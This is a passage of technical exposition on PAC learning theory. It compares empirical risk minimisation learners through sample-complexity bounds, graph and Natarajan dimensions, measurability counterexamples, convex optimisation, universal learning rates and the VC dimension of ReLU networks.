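If the candidates are all very similar, their sample errors fluctuate almost together. Comparing them is then more accurate than the general bound suggests, and ERM avoids the extra factor of √ln(1/L*).

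If two candidates disagree on a region of probability r, exactly one of them is wrong at each point of the region. Both have an error of about L*, so the probability that they agree and are both wrong is only about L* − r/2. The problem is therefore easier where they agree, so the learner restricts itself to that part and looks for another pair. After on the order of ln(1/L*) · ln ln(1/L*) rounds, the lowest error on what remains is at most about L*/ln(1/L*), which is small enough to cancel the logarithm in the ERM bound.

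The learner trains a second ERM output on the instances where some pair disagreed. This region has total probability of order L*, so an excess error of order √(d/(L*m)) within it adds only about √(L*d/m) overall. To classify a new instance, the learner checks whether any stored pair disagrees on it and uses the corresponding ERM output.

The first term of the resulting bound matches the lower bound, but the second has an extra factor of ln⁵(m/d). For m/d = 100,000, this factor is about 200,000, while the ln(m/d) factor for ERM is 11.5. As a safeguard, the learner also runs ordinary ERM and uses held-out examples to choose between the two outputs.

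### An optimal learner for every L*

Mathiasen and colleagues closed the remaining gap in August 2026 with a learner that matches the lower bound for every L*, up to a constant. The learner does not require L* or δ as input.

The learner goes back to the one-inclusion graph. In the agnostic case, the true labelling of the sample may be one that H cannot produce, so the graph has to include all 2^m labellings of m instances. The number of edges leaving a labelling v must then be allowed to grow with ρ, the fewest mistakes that any hypothesis makes on v. Mathiasen and colleagues direct the edges so that at most

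ρ + 120√(dρ) + 7,202d

of them leave v. Dividing by m turns this into a bound on the average error when each instance takes a turn as the new one. If L′ is the lowest sample error in H, the bound is L′ + 120√(dL′/m) + 7,202d/m, which has the form of the lower bound. Long had directed the edges of this larger graph in the 1990s, but with a coefficient of 15 on ρ. That gives an error bound of at least 15L*, which is useful only when L* is very small.

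An ERM learner determines the direction of each edge. When it is trained on the labels of a random half of the instances, two labellings that differ only at an instance x outside that half give the same output, which is wrong at x for exactly one of them. Averaging over random halves splits the edge between these labellings in proportion to how often the output is wrong at x for each. A chaining bound on Rademacher complexity limits the total share of edges that each labelling receives. The limit holds separately for every subset of the instances, and this localisation gives √(dρ) instead of the larger √(dm). Hall's theorem then converts the split into an assignment of each whole edge to one of its ends.

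Two further steps turn this into a learner with a high-confidence guarantee. The first is to average the predictions of the classifiers trained on the first k examples, the first k + 1, and so on up to 2k − 1, which gives each instance a score between −1 and 1. The second is to choose a cut-off for the score by running ERM over all cut-offs on held-out examples. At least one cut-off does as well as predicting each label at random with the probability given by the score. Predicting by the sign of the score instead could double the error, which would only change the constant in the realizable case but here would replace L* with 2L*.

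With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most

2 · 10^8 · (√(L*(d + ln(48/δ))/m) + (d + ln(48/δ))/m).

For L* = 1/4 in the running example, this requires nearly 2 × 10^21 examples, while the finite-class bound for ERM requires 3.97 million. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) adapts the averaging method to hypotheses that leave some instances unlabelled, a setting in which ERM can fail.

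### Deterministic labels outside H

The agnostic lower bounds rely on labels that are noisy, or at least look noisy. Often an instance determines its label completely, but by a rule too complicated for H. For example, a detailed medical scan may show whether a patient has a certain abnormality, even though no hypothesis in H is always right. In this case, which Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner studied in 2014, a learner that has seen an instance with its label knows the label of every later copy, and can gain by memorising it.

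ERM learners cannot use this knowledge, because they have to return a member of H. Suppose H contains only the all-0 and all-1 hypotheses on two instances, a and b, where a has label 1 and probability just above 0.505, and b has label 0. The error of the all-1 hypothesis is then lower by slightly more than 0.01. An ERM learner returns the hypothesis that matches the more common label in the sample, so for ε = δ = 0.01 it has to solve the biased-coin problem from earlier and needs about 54,100 examples. A learner that keeps the labels it has seen and uses the ERM output only for unseen instances can fail only if a is missing from the sample, so 7 examples are enough.

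The benefit depends on the diameter K of H, the largest number of instances on which two hypotheses in H disagree. If K is finite, Ben-David and Urner showed that memorisation alone succeeds with about K/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. In November 2026, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* reduced the dependence on K to K^(1/3) by combining memorisation with ERM.

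The exponent 1/3 already appears with two hypotheses. Suppose they disagree on K instances of total probability q, and n of the m examples fall there. If the better hypothesis is more accurate in this region by much more than about 1/√n, ERM usually picks it. If the difference is smaller, a wrong choice adds at most about q/√n to the error, while memorising the n labels reduces the error by on the order of qn/K. The reduction outweighs the added error once n is above about K^(2/3). For smaller n, the added error is at most about √n/m, because q is about n/m, and this is at most about K^(1/3)/m. Apart from the confidence term, on the order of K^(1/3)/ε examples are therefore enough.

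The full bound for two hypotheses is

m ≤ 8 · (K^(1/3) · ln(4/δ)^(2/3) + 2 ln(4/δ))/ε.

For K = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about 36,000 examples, fewer than the 54,100 that every learner needs when labels can be noisy. For a general class of VC dimension d, the bound is of order K^(1/3) · d^(2/3)/ε, up to logarithmic factors, when δ is held constant. For every d and every large enough K, some class needs this many examples.

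If K is infinite, memorising may not help at all. For example, a half-plane can label three small discs, one around each corner of a triangle, in any combination. Each disc contains infinitely many instances, so a sample may never include the same one twice. If a biased coin fixes each instance's label in advance, such a sample looks just like one with fresh label noise. The same construction works in higher dimensions, so for half-spaces every learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and ERM is again close to optimal.

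## Problems in which ERM learners differ without limit

The result that all ERM learners are nearly equally good assumes that there are only two labels, that the events in the proofs have well-defined probabilities, and that the loss counts mistakes. If we drop any one of these assumptions, there are problems that one ERM learner solves easily and another never learns.

### Labels that name the hypothesis

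Daniely and colleagues give a learning problem with many labels. Let X be a finite set of instances. The labels are all the subsets of X and one further label, called star. For each subset A, the hypothesis h_A labels every instance in A with A and every other instance with star. One example with a label other than star therefore identifies the target.

This example has two ERM learners, which differ only when every label in the sample is star. In that case, the good learner returns h_∅, which labels everything star, while the bad learner returns h_A, where A is the set of all instances missing from the sample. Both hypotheses fit the sample.

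The good learner makes a mistake only if the target is some h_A and the sample misses A entirely. By the same argument as for the empty-first learner, ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough, however large X is.

Suppose the target is h_∅. The bad learner is then wrong on every instance it has not seen. As in the earlier lower bound for every learner, let one instance be common and divide the remaining probability, here 2ε, equally among the others. The error stays above ε until the sample contains at least half of these rare instances, and after (|X| − 1)/(6ε) examples the learner still fails with probability at least 0.027. For 1,000 instances and ε = δ = 0.01, the bad learner needs more than 16,650 examples, while the good one needs at most 459. Adding another instance roughly doubles the number of labels and raises the bad learner's lower bound by about 17 examples, but the good learner's upper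 bound stays the same.

If X is infinite, let H contain h_A for every finite set A and every set A whose complement is finite. The good learner's guarantee stays the same. For any m, take the uniform distribution on 2m instances, again with target h_∅. After m examples, the bad learner has seen at most half of these instances, so its error is at least 1/2. Since this holds for every m, its sample complexity is infinite. On any one distribution over a countable X, the bad learner's error tends to zero, but no sample size works for all distributions. If X is the interval [0, 1] and D is uniform, its error is 1 at every sample size.

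This cannot happen with two labels. If we replace every label A by 1 and star by 0, the hypotheses become all the labellings of X, so H shatters X and every learner needs on the order of |X|/ε examples. A binary class rich enough to allow the bad learner's mistakes also makes the good learner fail. With more labels, a hypothesis can be wrong in many ways, and a label can identify the target hypothesis.

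### The graph and Natarajan dimensions

Two generalisations of the VC dimension, both due to Balas Natarajan, separate the two effects.

The hypothesis class H G-shatters a set S if there is a labelling f of S such that, for every subset T of S, some hypothesis in H agrees with f on T and disagrees with it at every other point of S. The graph dimension d_G is the size of the largest set that H G-shatters.

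A hypothesis class H N-shatters a set S if there are two labellings f₁ and f₂ that differ at every point of S and, for every subset T of S, some hypothesis in H equals f₁ on T and f₂ on the rest of S. The Natarajan dimension d_N is the size of the largest set that H N-shatters.

Every N-shattered set is also G-shattered (take f = f₁), so d_N ≤ d_G. With two labels, a hypothesis that disagrees with f at a point can take only one value there. Both definitions then require the hypotheses to produce every labelling of S, so both dimensions equal the VC dimension d.

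In the star example, H G-shatters all of X. If f is star everywhere, then for any T ⊆ X the hypothesis h_{X∖T} agrees with f exactly on T, so d_G = |X|. The Natarajan dimension is only 1, because N-shattering two points would require two hypotheses that give the first point the same non-star label A and the second point different labels, but only h_A uses the label A.

The Natarajan dimension gives a lower bound for every learner. On an N-shattered set, H contains a copy of the binary class of all labellings, so the earlier lower bounds apply with d_N in place of d.

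### Why the graph dimension governs the worst ERM learner

Daniely and colleagues prove that m_ERM in the realizable case lies between constant multiples of

(d_G + ln(1/δ))/ε and (d_G ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The upper bound follows from the binary theorem. Each hypothesis g in H defines a binary function on pairs (x, y) that equals 1 if g(x) = y and 0 otherwise. These functions form a binary class whose VC dimension is d_G. A hypothesis fits a sample if its function equals 1 on every pair in the sample, so an ERM learner for H becomes an ERM learner for the binary class, with the same error.

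For the lower bound, let S be a G-shattered set of size d_G ≥ 2, with labelling f. Some hypothesis in H equals f on all of S, so f can be the target. G-shattering guarantees that, for any sample from S labelled by f, H contains a hypothesis that agrees with f on the sample and disagrees with it on the rest of S. An ERM learner that always returns such a hypothesis is wrong on every point of S outside its sample, like the bad learner in the star example. Under the same distribution, it therefore needs more than (d_G − 1)/(6ε) examples when δ ≤ 1/100. As in the binary case, the confidence term comes from samples that contain only the common point.

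If d_G is infinite, there are disjoint G-shattered sets of every size, and a single ERM learner can behave this way on all of them. For every sample size, there is a distribution on which this learner fails. So every class with infinite graph dimension has an ERM learner that does not learn it, even if another ERM learner does.

### How far apart the dimensions can be

With k labels, the ratio d_G/d_N is at most of order ln k. The proof compares two counts. A G-shattered set of n points has at least 2^n different labellings, one for each subset T. A bound of David Haussler and Philip Long, which Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets*, discuss and improve, generalises the lemma of Sauer and Shelah. It limits the number of labellings of n points to

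C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) · K + … + C(n, d_N) · K^(d_N), where K = k(k − 1)/2

is the number of pairs of labels. This is at most (enk²/(2d_N))^(d_N). Setting n = d_G and t = d_G/d_N, and taking logarithms, gives

t ≤ 2 log₂ k + log₂ t + 0.45.

The term log₂ t is small compared with t, so t is at most of order ln k. For 1,000 labels, t is at most about 25. The star example has 2^|X| + 1 labels and a ratio of |X|, so no bound of smaller order than ln k can hold.

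For a moderate number of labels, then, the choice of ERM learner still has a limited effect. In the agnostic case the constant factor of the binary theorem becomes a factor of order ln k, which is 2.3 for the ten digits and 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 words. In the realizable case, Daniely and colleagues show that the logarithms can be added instead of multiplied. Every ERM learner succeeds with a number of examples of order

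(d_N(ln(1/ε) + ln k + ln d_N) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

### Counting what one learner can output

The growth function counts the labellings that H produces, so it gives the good and the bad learner the same bound. Daniely and colleagues replace it with a count for a single learner. They take 2m examples that some hypothesis in H fits, train the learner on every half of them, and count the different labellings that its outputs give to all 2m instances. The algorithm-dependent growth function Π(m) is the largest such count over all choices of the 2m examples.

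In the double-sampling proof, the union bound then needs to cover only these labellings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error is at most

12 ln(2Π(m)/δ)/m.

For the good learner in the star example, Π(m) is at most 2, because it returns either the target or h_∅. With ε = δ = 0.01, the bound requires 7,190 examples, which is far more than 459 but does not depend on |X|. For the bad learner, when 2m distinct instances are all labelled star, each half gives a different output. Π(m) is therefore at least the number of halves, which exceeds 2^m for m > 1. The bound on the error is then above 8, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

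The paper concludes from this comparison that, as a rough principle, a good ERM learner considers few hypotheses for each target. The bad learner might return any hypothesis in H when the target is h_∅.

One way to apply the principle is to restrict the labels that the learner uses. If an ERM learner never predicts a label that is absent from its sample, at most 2m labels can appear in its outputs, and 2m takes the place of k in the count. The number of examples is then of order

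(d_N(ln(1/ε) + ln d_N) + ln(1/δ))/ε,

even if there are infinitely many labels. For example, let each hypothesis correspond to a ball in n-dimensional space, giving points inside the ball its centre as their label and points outside it the label star. Include the hypothesis that labels everything star. This class has d_N = 1 and d_G = n + 1. An ERM learner that does not invent centres needs on the order of (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, whatever n is, while the worst ERM learner needs on the order of n/ε or more.

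A class is symmetric if renaming the labels of any hypothesis always gives another hypothesis in the class. Daniely and colleagues prove that, if d_N is finite, each hypothesis in such a class uses at most 2d_N + 1 labels, and d_G is at most of order d_N ln d_N. All ERM learners are therefore again within logarithmic factors of one another, and these factors do not involve k. The star example is far from symmetric, because its labels carry information about the hypothesis.

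### When no ERM learner is good

Daniely and colleagues conjectured that every class has a good ERM learner, whose sample complexity depends on d_N but not on k. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz refuted this with a smaller version of the star class, which keeps only the hypotheses h_A where A contains half of the instances. The target h_A is chosen at random and D is uniform on the instances outside A, so every example is labelled star. A proper learner has to return some h_B, which is wrong on every instance in B outside A. To achieve low error, the learner has to find nearly all of A, but a small sample rules out only a few instances.

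Every proper learner therefore needs on the order of (|X| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. An improper learner can return h_∅ and needs only ln(1/δ)/ε. The one-point sets without the empty set showed the same effect in binary classification, but there the gap was only a logarithmic factor. Here the gap grows without limit as |X| grows, and an infinite version of the class is learnable, but no ERM learner learns it, however it breaks ties.

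The gaps are smaller for classes used in practice. For multiclass linear classifiers, which are used in multiclass support vector machines and structured prediction, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz find ERM learners whose sample complexity has an extra factor that depends on the number of labels. They also construct computationally efficient learners without this factor.

A third dimension, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension, determines whether a multiclass problem is learnable. It is the size of the largest set of points on which H contains a pseudo-cube, which is a finite, non-empty collection of labellings such that, for each labelling and each point, another labelling in the collection differs from it only at that point. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, proved that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite,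 and constructed a class with d_N = 1 that is not learnable. Their upper bound on the number of examples needed grew like the DS dimension to the power 1.5. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, showed that the best learner needs only on the order of (DS dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, a result that Li uses as the sharp benchmark. This learner is a majority vote of one-inclusion predictors, not an ERM learner. Simple substitutes for ERM do not work in general either. Hou (2026), in *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability*, studies rules that fix a score for every hypothesis at every test point in advance, then predict with the lowest-scoring hypothesis that fits the sample. Hou constructs a class that can be learned from ln(2/δ)/ε examples, but not by any rule of this kind.

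### Events without a probability

On uncountable instance spaces, the theorem requires the measure-theoretic condition mentioned earlier as well as binary labels. In August 2026, Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues showed in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* that finite VC dimension alone does not guarantee that every ERM learner succeeds. Using only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, they constructed a class with d = 1 and a consistent learner that fails at every sample size.

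The hypotheses are Borel subsets of [0, 1], meaning sets that can be built from intervals by countably many unions, intersections and complements. They are the empty set, the whole interval and an increasing family of sets C_α. Any two of them are nested, so they form a chain. A chain cannot shatter two points, because one of the points belongs to every set that contains the other. Under a suitable distribution, each C_α has probability zero, but every Borel set containing the union Y of all the C_α has probability 1.

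A countable union of sets of probability zero has probability zero, so the chain has to be uncountably long. Let κ be the smallest number of null sets (sets of length zero) whose union is not null. Campos and colleagues take κ null sets with a non-null union and go through them in order. At each step, fewer than κ sets have appeared, so their union is null, and they choose a Borel null set containing it as the next C_α. The union Y of the whole chain is not null, and conditioning the uniform distribution on the smallest Borel set containing Y, up to null sets, gives the required distribution.

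The learner returns the empty set if no label is 1. If all the points labelled 1 lie in Y, it returns the smallest C_α that contains them. Otherwise it returns the whole interval. Its output always fits the sample. Suppose the target is the whole interval, so every label is 1. Whenever the sample lies in Y, the learner returns a set of probability zero, and its error is 1. Any Borel set of samples that contains all these samples has probability 1, for every m.

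#### The step that breaks

The two-sample argument fails because it relies on calculating the probability of one event in two different orders. The number of labellings does not cause the failure, since the sets in a chain can label 2m points in at most 2m + 1 ways.

Let x and x′ be independent points drawn from Y. For any fixed x, the set C_α at which x enters the chain has probability zero, so x′ enters later with probability 1. By the same reasoning, for any fixed x′, x enters later with probability 1. If the event that x enters before x′ had a well-defined probability, that probability would have to be both 1 and 0.

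The event B′ in the two-sample proof is also not measurable here. Given a sample S in Y, the learner's output almost surely misses every point of S′, so B′ is almost certain. But if we fix 2m points and divide them at random, B′ occurs only if the points that enter last land in S′, which is very unlikely. If B′ were measurable, the two calculations would have to agree.

Blumer and colleagues gave a similar example in 1989, adapting a construction by Mark Durst and Richard Dudley. They assumed the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The points of [0, 1] can then be ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors, and the sets of predecessors form the chain. ZFC can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, so the example showed only that ZFC cannot prove the theorem without a measurability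 condition. Vladimir Pestov later obtained partial results from a weaker assumption, Martin's Axiom. The 2026 construction needs no extra assumption, so it shows that the theorem is false without such a condition.

Campos and colleagues do not rule out that another learner succeeds on their class, and a small change in tie-breaking is enough to produce one. Suppose the learner returns the whole interval whenever every label is 1, and otherwise proceeds as before. It can now make mistakes only if the target is some C_β. Consider the sets in the chain that leave out more than ε of the probability of C_β. There are fewer than κ of them, so their union leaves out at least ε. If the learner returns one of these sets, or returns the empty set when C_β has probability above ε, then no example fell in a certain region of probability at least ε. If it returns the whole interval with error above ε,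 then no example fell in the complement of C_β. Each of these two kinds of failure has probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.01 that is 530 examples, whereas no finite number is enough for the original learner.

Ordinary classes do not have this problem. Thresholds, boxes and half-spaces are universally separable, meaning that every hypothesis is a pointwise limit of hypotheses from one countable subclass, such as the thresholds at rational numbers. Whether B′ occurs then depends on only countably many hypotheses, so B′ has a well-defined probability. Every class is also universally separable when the instance space is countable, as it is for any data a computer can store exactly.

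### Regression

Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, study regression with labels between 0 and 1 and the absolute difference between prediction and label as the loss, assuming that some hypothesis predicts every label exactly. They define a graph dimension for each scale γ by replacing "disagrees with f" with "differs from f by more than γ". Every ERM learner learns the class if and only if this dimension is finite for all γ > 0. As in the multiclass case, they give classes on which some ERM learners do much better than others, and classes on which a near-optimal learner has to be improper.

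Uniform convergence can also fail while every ERM learner succeeds. In one construction, the instances are divided into d parts, and each hypothesis has a high or a low value on each part, with a small number added to every value to encode the whole list of choices. One exact label reveals the code, so every ERM learner finds the target after a single example. But the hypotheses can take every combination of high and low values on d points, so the number of examples needed for uniform convergence grows without limit as d increases. This construction requires exact labels. In agnostic regression, a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds, so every ERM learner for a learnable class succeeds.

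### Convex optimisation

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, consider a more general setting, in which the learner chooses an object of any kind and each example assigns a loss to it. In stochastic convex optimisation, a special case, the learner chooses a vector w in the unit ball of n-dimensional space, and each example supplies a convex function of w whose value changes by no more than the distance w moves. An ERM learner minimises the average of these functions over the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found learnable problems of this kind in which some ERM learners fail.

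In their examples, the number of dimensions n had to be much larger than the sample size m. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that n proportional to m is enough. The construction, explained in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024), uses 2^m unit vectors, no two of which point in similar directions. Such a set exists when n is a constant multiple of m. Each training example is a random subset V of these vectors, and the loss of w is the larger of 1/2 and the largest inner product of w with a vector in V.

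The zero vector has loss 1/2 on every example, which is the lowest possible. Each of the 2^m vectors is absent from all m sampled subsets with probability 2^(−m), so with probability about 0.63 at least one vector u is absent from all of them. This u also has an average loss of 1/2 on the sample, so an ERM learner may return it. On a new example, u belongs to V half the time and then has loss 1, so its expected loss is 3/4. An ERM learner can therefore return u even though the zero vector is optimal, just as it could return unseen points instead of the empty set in binary classification. The difference between ERM learners grew only with a logarithm in that case, but here it grows with the dimension.

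Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that Feldman's lower bound for the worst ERM learner is tight up to logarithmic factors. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (2026) compares this bound with the sample complexity of stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small step for each example instead of minimising the average loss, and with the number of examples needed for uniform convergence. The last column ignores constants and further logarithms.

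| Requirement | Order of the number of examples | n = 1,000,000, ε = δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent succeeds | ln(1/δ)/ε² | 46,000 |
| Every ERM learner succeeds | n/ε + ln(1/δ)/ε² | 100 million |
| Uniform convergence holds | (n + ln(1/δ))/ε² | 10 billion |

The dimension does not appear in the first row, so as the dimension grows, the worst ERM learner can need arbitrarily many times more examples than gradient descent. The other two rows differ by a factor of up to 1/ε, so a proof through uniform convergence can overestimate the number of examples ERM needs here by that factor, although it gave the right order for agnostic binary classification.

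A better tie-breaking rule makes ERM work in Feldman's example, but not in every convex problem. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) constructs problems in 6m dimensions where the empirical risk has a unique minimiser, which overfits. Every ERM learner returns this minimiser, whatever its tie-breaking rule.

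## What the worst-case comparison leaves out

In binary classification, ERM learners are guaranteed to be nearly equally good only when each is judged on its worst distribution. On a given problem, their errors can differ greatly when the sample is small compared with d, or when the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows. Modern neural networks usually have more weights than training examples, so their samples are often small compared with d.

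### Samples smaller than the VC dimension

Suppose H shatters 1,000 points, D is uniform on them, and the learner receives 100 examples. On average, the sample contains about 95 different points, and the unseen points have total probability 0.905. One ERM learner labels every unseen point 0, and another labels every unseen point 1. If the true labels are all 0, the first learner has error zero and the second has an average error of 90.5%. If the true labels are all 1, the errors are reversed.

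If we average over all 2^1000 possible targets, as in the earlier lower bound for every learner, every ERM learner has the same error, 45.2%, and no other learner can do better. This equality means only that none of them has a useful guarantee.

However, ERM learners are close when compared by the number of examples they need. On this distribution, every ERM learner has an expected error of at most 5% after 2,995 examples, whatever the target. No learner can bring its expected error, averaged over all targets, down to 5% with fewer than 2,302. These two numbers differ by a factor of only 1.3, even though after 100 examples one learner's error can be 0 and another's 90.5%.

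*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of inductive bias, the assumptions that a learner brings to the data. A restriction bias, such as the choice of H, limits the hypotheses that the learner considers, and a preference bias, such as a tie-breaking rule, ranks those that remain. In the example, H does not restrict how the 1,000 points can be labelled, so the error depends entirely on whether the tie-breaking rule suits the target.

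### Learning curves

A learning curve shows a learner's expected error as the sample size m grows while the distribution stays fixed. David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro found in experiments in the early 1990s that these curves can fall much faster than the worst-case theory predicts.

An example with a single point explains the difference. Suppose a learner mislabels a point of probability p until the sample contains it, and makes no other mistakes. Its expected error after m examples is p(1 − p)^m, which falls exponentially for any fixed p. But the worst p changes with m: it is 1/(m + 1), which gives an error of about 1/(em). At m = 1,000, the worst-case error is 0.00037, while the error for p = 0.01 is only 0.0000004. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) illustrates the same effect with a family of curves that each fall exponentially,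 although their upper envelope falls only polynomially.

Steve Hanneke and Mingyue Xu classified the possible learning curves for ERM in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*. In their definition, ERM learns H at rate R if, for every realizable distribution, there are constants C and c such that every ERM learner has expected error at most C · R(cm) for all m. The constants may depend on the distribution, whereas in the worst-case theory the same constants must work for all distributions. A distribution counts as realizable here if hypotheses in H come arbitrarily close to zero error, even if none reaches it.

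For classes with at least three hypotheses, there are exactly four possibilities:

| Rate for the worst ERM learner | Property of H | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−m) | finite | all labellings of ten points |
| 1/m | infinite, no infinite star-eluder sequence | thresholds |
| ln(m)/m | infinite star-eluder sequence, d finite | one-point sets on 1, 2, 3, …; half-planes |
| arbitrarily slow | d infinite | sets of points within a single block, described below |

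A star-eluder sequence is an infinite sequence of labelled points, divided into groups of 1, 2, 3, … points. Each group must be a star set for the hypotheses that fit all the earlier groups, with the given labels as its centre. In such a sequence, the data never rule out large star sets.

### How the four rates arise

For a finite class, let p be the smallest non-zero error of any hypothesis. By the union bound, every consistent learner has an expected error of at most |H|e^(−pm) after m examples. This bound may need many examples to become useful. With 1,024 hypotheses and p equal to one in a million, it stays above 1 until m reaches 6.9 million. A universal rate describes the eventual shape of the learning curve, but nobody can calculate a sample size from it without knowing the distribution.

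Thresholds on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … give an example of the rate 1/m. The class contains each hypothesis h_t, which labels x with 1 if x ≥ t and 0 otherwise, and the hypothesis that labels everything 0. Each x has probability 2^(−x) and the label 0. One ERM learner places its threshold just above the largest number in the sample, so it errs only when a new number exceeds all m sample numbers. This happens with probability at most 1/(m + 1), by symmetry, and the actual probability is about 0.72/m.

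Another ERM learner returns the smallest set that fits the sample. On this distribution it makes no mistakes. If the target is a threshold, it errs only until the sample contains the smallest number that has positive probability and label 1, so its error falls exponentially. The worst-case sample complexities of the two learners differ by at most a constant factor, but only this one has an exponential learning curve on every distribution.

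The same happens with the empty-first and empty-last learners for one-point sets. The earlier comparison used a different uniform distribution for each ε, but a single distribution is enough to show the logarithm. Divide the instances into blocks of 2, 4, 8, … points, numbered in order, and give the block of 2^t points total probability 2^(−t), so that each of its points has probability 4^(−t). Let all labels be 0.

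Seeing every point in the block takes about 4^t · ln(2^t) examples. After half that many, which we call m, about 2^(t/2) of the points are still unseen on average. The empty-last learner returns the lowest-numbered unseen point, so its error is very likely to be at least 4^(−t), or roughly ln(m)/(4m). The empty-first learner has zero error on this distribution, and its expected error falls exponentially on every other distribution.

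The fourth rate occurs only when d is infinite. Let the instances form blocks of every finite size. For every set of points within one block, let there be a hypothesis that labels those points 1 and everything else 0. Choose any rate R(m) that tends to zero, however slowly. For each t, pick a sample size m_t with R(m_t) below 2^(−t)/2, then spread probability 2^(−t) evenly over a separate block of at least 2m_t points. Again let all labels be 0. After m_t examples, at least half of that block is missing from the sample. Consider an ERM learner that finds the first of the chosen blocks with at least half its points missing and labels those missing points 1. Its error after m_t examples is above R(m_t). This learner counts even though it is designed for this distribution, because the definition covers every ERM learner.

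The error of the ERM learner that returns the smallest consistent set again falls exponentially on every distribution. No learner has a worst-case guarantee for this class because d is infinite, so the worst-case theory does not distinguish between these two ERM learners. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* considers the worst ERM learner for each class and leaves the rates of the best one to future work.

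### What d and the star number miss

An infinite star number is necessary but not sufficient for the rate ln(m)/m. In one of Hanneke and Xu's examples, each hypothesis belongs to a block and assigns the label 1 to one point of that block and to all points of earlier blocks. Every block is a star set, and the blocks grow without limit, so the star number is infinite and the worst-case guarantee for ERM contains a logarithm. But one example with label 0 rules out all hypotheses from later blocks and leaves finitely many, so the error on any fixed distribution is at most of order 1/m.

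The VC dimension can also stop affecting the error bound as the sample grows. Suppose a class contains every hypothesis that assigns any labels to k special points and the label 1 to exactly one whole number. Its VC dimension is d = k + 1. On a fixed distribution, the sample eventually contains every special point that has positive probability, and the learner only has to find which whole number has the label 1. For large m, the error bound is therefore of order ln(m)/m, without a factor of d.

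### Fixed distributions without a perfect hypothesis

The sequel, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, finds three rates for the excess error. The rate is e^(−m) if H is finite and arbitrarily slow if d is infinite. If H is infinite but d is finite, the rate is o(m^(−1/2)), meaning that the excess error multiplied by √m tends to zero on every distribution. No single faster rate holds for all distributions.

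A biased coin shows why finite classes have exponential learning curves. Suppose each label is 1 with probability (1 + η)/2, and an ERM learner predicts the majority label among m examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, it chooses the wrong label with probability at most e^(−mη²/2). For η = 0.1 and 2,000 examples, its expected excess error is below 0.000005. The worst η for that sample size gives about 0.0038. The worst-case rate of 1/√m comes from choosing a less biased coin each time the sample grows.

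In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) determined the best rates any learner can achieve. For infinite classes, these depend on whether H has an infinite Littlestone tree, a binary tree of instances in which, for each finite path, some hypothesis in H fits the labels along it. If H has no such tree, the best learner's curve is nearly exponential. Thresholds on the whole numbers have no such tree, so the best learner can converge far faster than the o(m^(−1/2)) rate guaranteed for every ERM learner. Half-planes and thresholds on the real line do have one, and their best agnostic rate is also o(m^(−1/2)).

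The two criteria can rank learners differently. In regression with squared loss and M candidate functions, Høgsgaard and colleagues show that ERM has exponential learning curves, but its worst-case excess error is of order √(ln(M)/m), while the best possible order is ln(M)/m. Star estimation, which averages functions, achieves the better worst-case rate but lacks exponential learning curves. Q-aggregation, another averaging method, achieves both. For countably infinite classes, they prove that a trade-off between the two criteria is unavoidable.

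### The VC dimension of neural networks

A neural network's architecture fixes how its units connect, and training chooses the weights. The functions that the architecture can compute with different weights form its hypothesis class. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks whose units output the larger of zero and a weighted sum, known as ReLU networks. With W weights and L layers, the VC dimension is at most of order

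W · L · ln W.

For almost every combination of W and L, there is a network with VC dimension at least of order W · L · ln(W/L). This lower bound applies only to the networks constructed to prove it, while the upper bound holds for every architecture.

The construction stores a list of labels in the binary digits of a weight. Given two indices, j and i, the network's first layer selects the weight a_j, and later layers extract its i-th digit. Since we can choose the digits freely, a network with on the order of n + k weights can shatter n · k pairs of indices. More layers let the network extract more digits, so d can be much larger than the number of weights.

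CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights in 18 layers, so W · L is about 200 million. The formula alone does not establish that this architecture's VC dimension is that large, but experiments suggest a lower bound. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that many networks can fit their training images perfectly even when the labels are random.

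Such a fit is evidence that d is large. If we merge the ten random labels into two groups of five, the network has fitted 50,000 random binary labels. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with d at most 24,000 can produce fewer than one in 10^17 of the possible labellings, so a network with d that small would almost certainly have failed to fit them. With d = 24,000 and 50,000 examples, the general bound on the error of a consistent learner is 3.4, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

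### Perfect fits with different test errors

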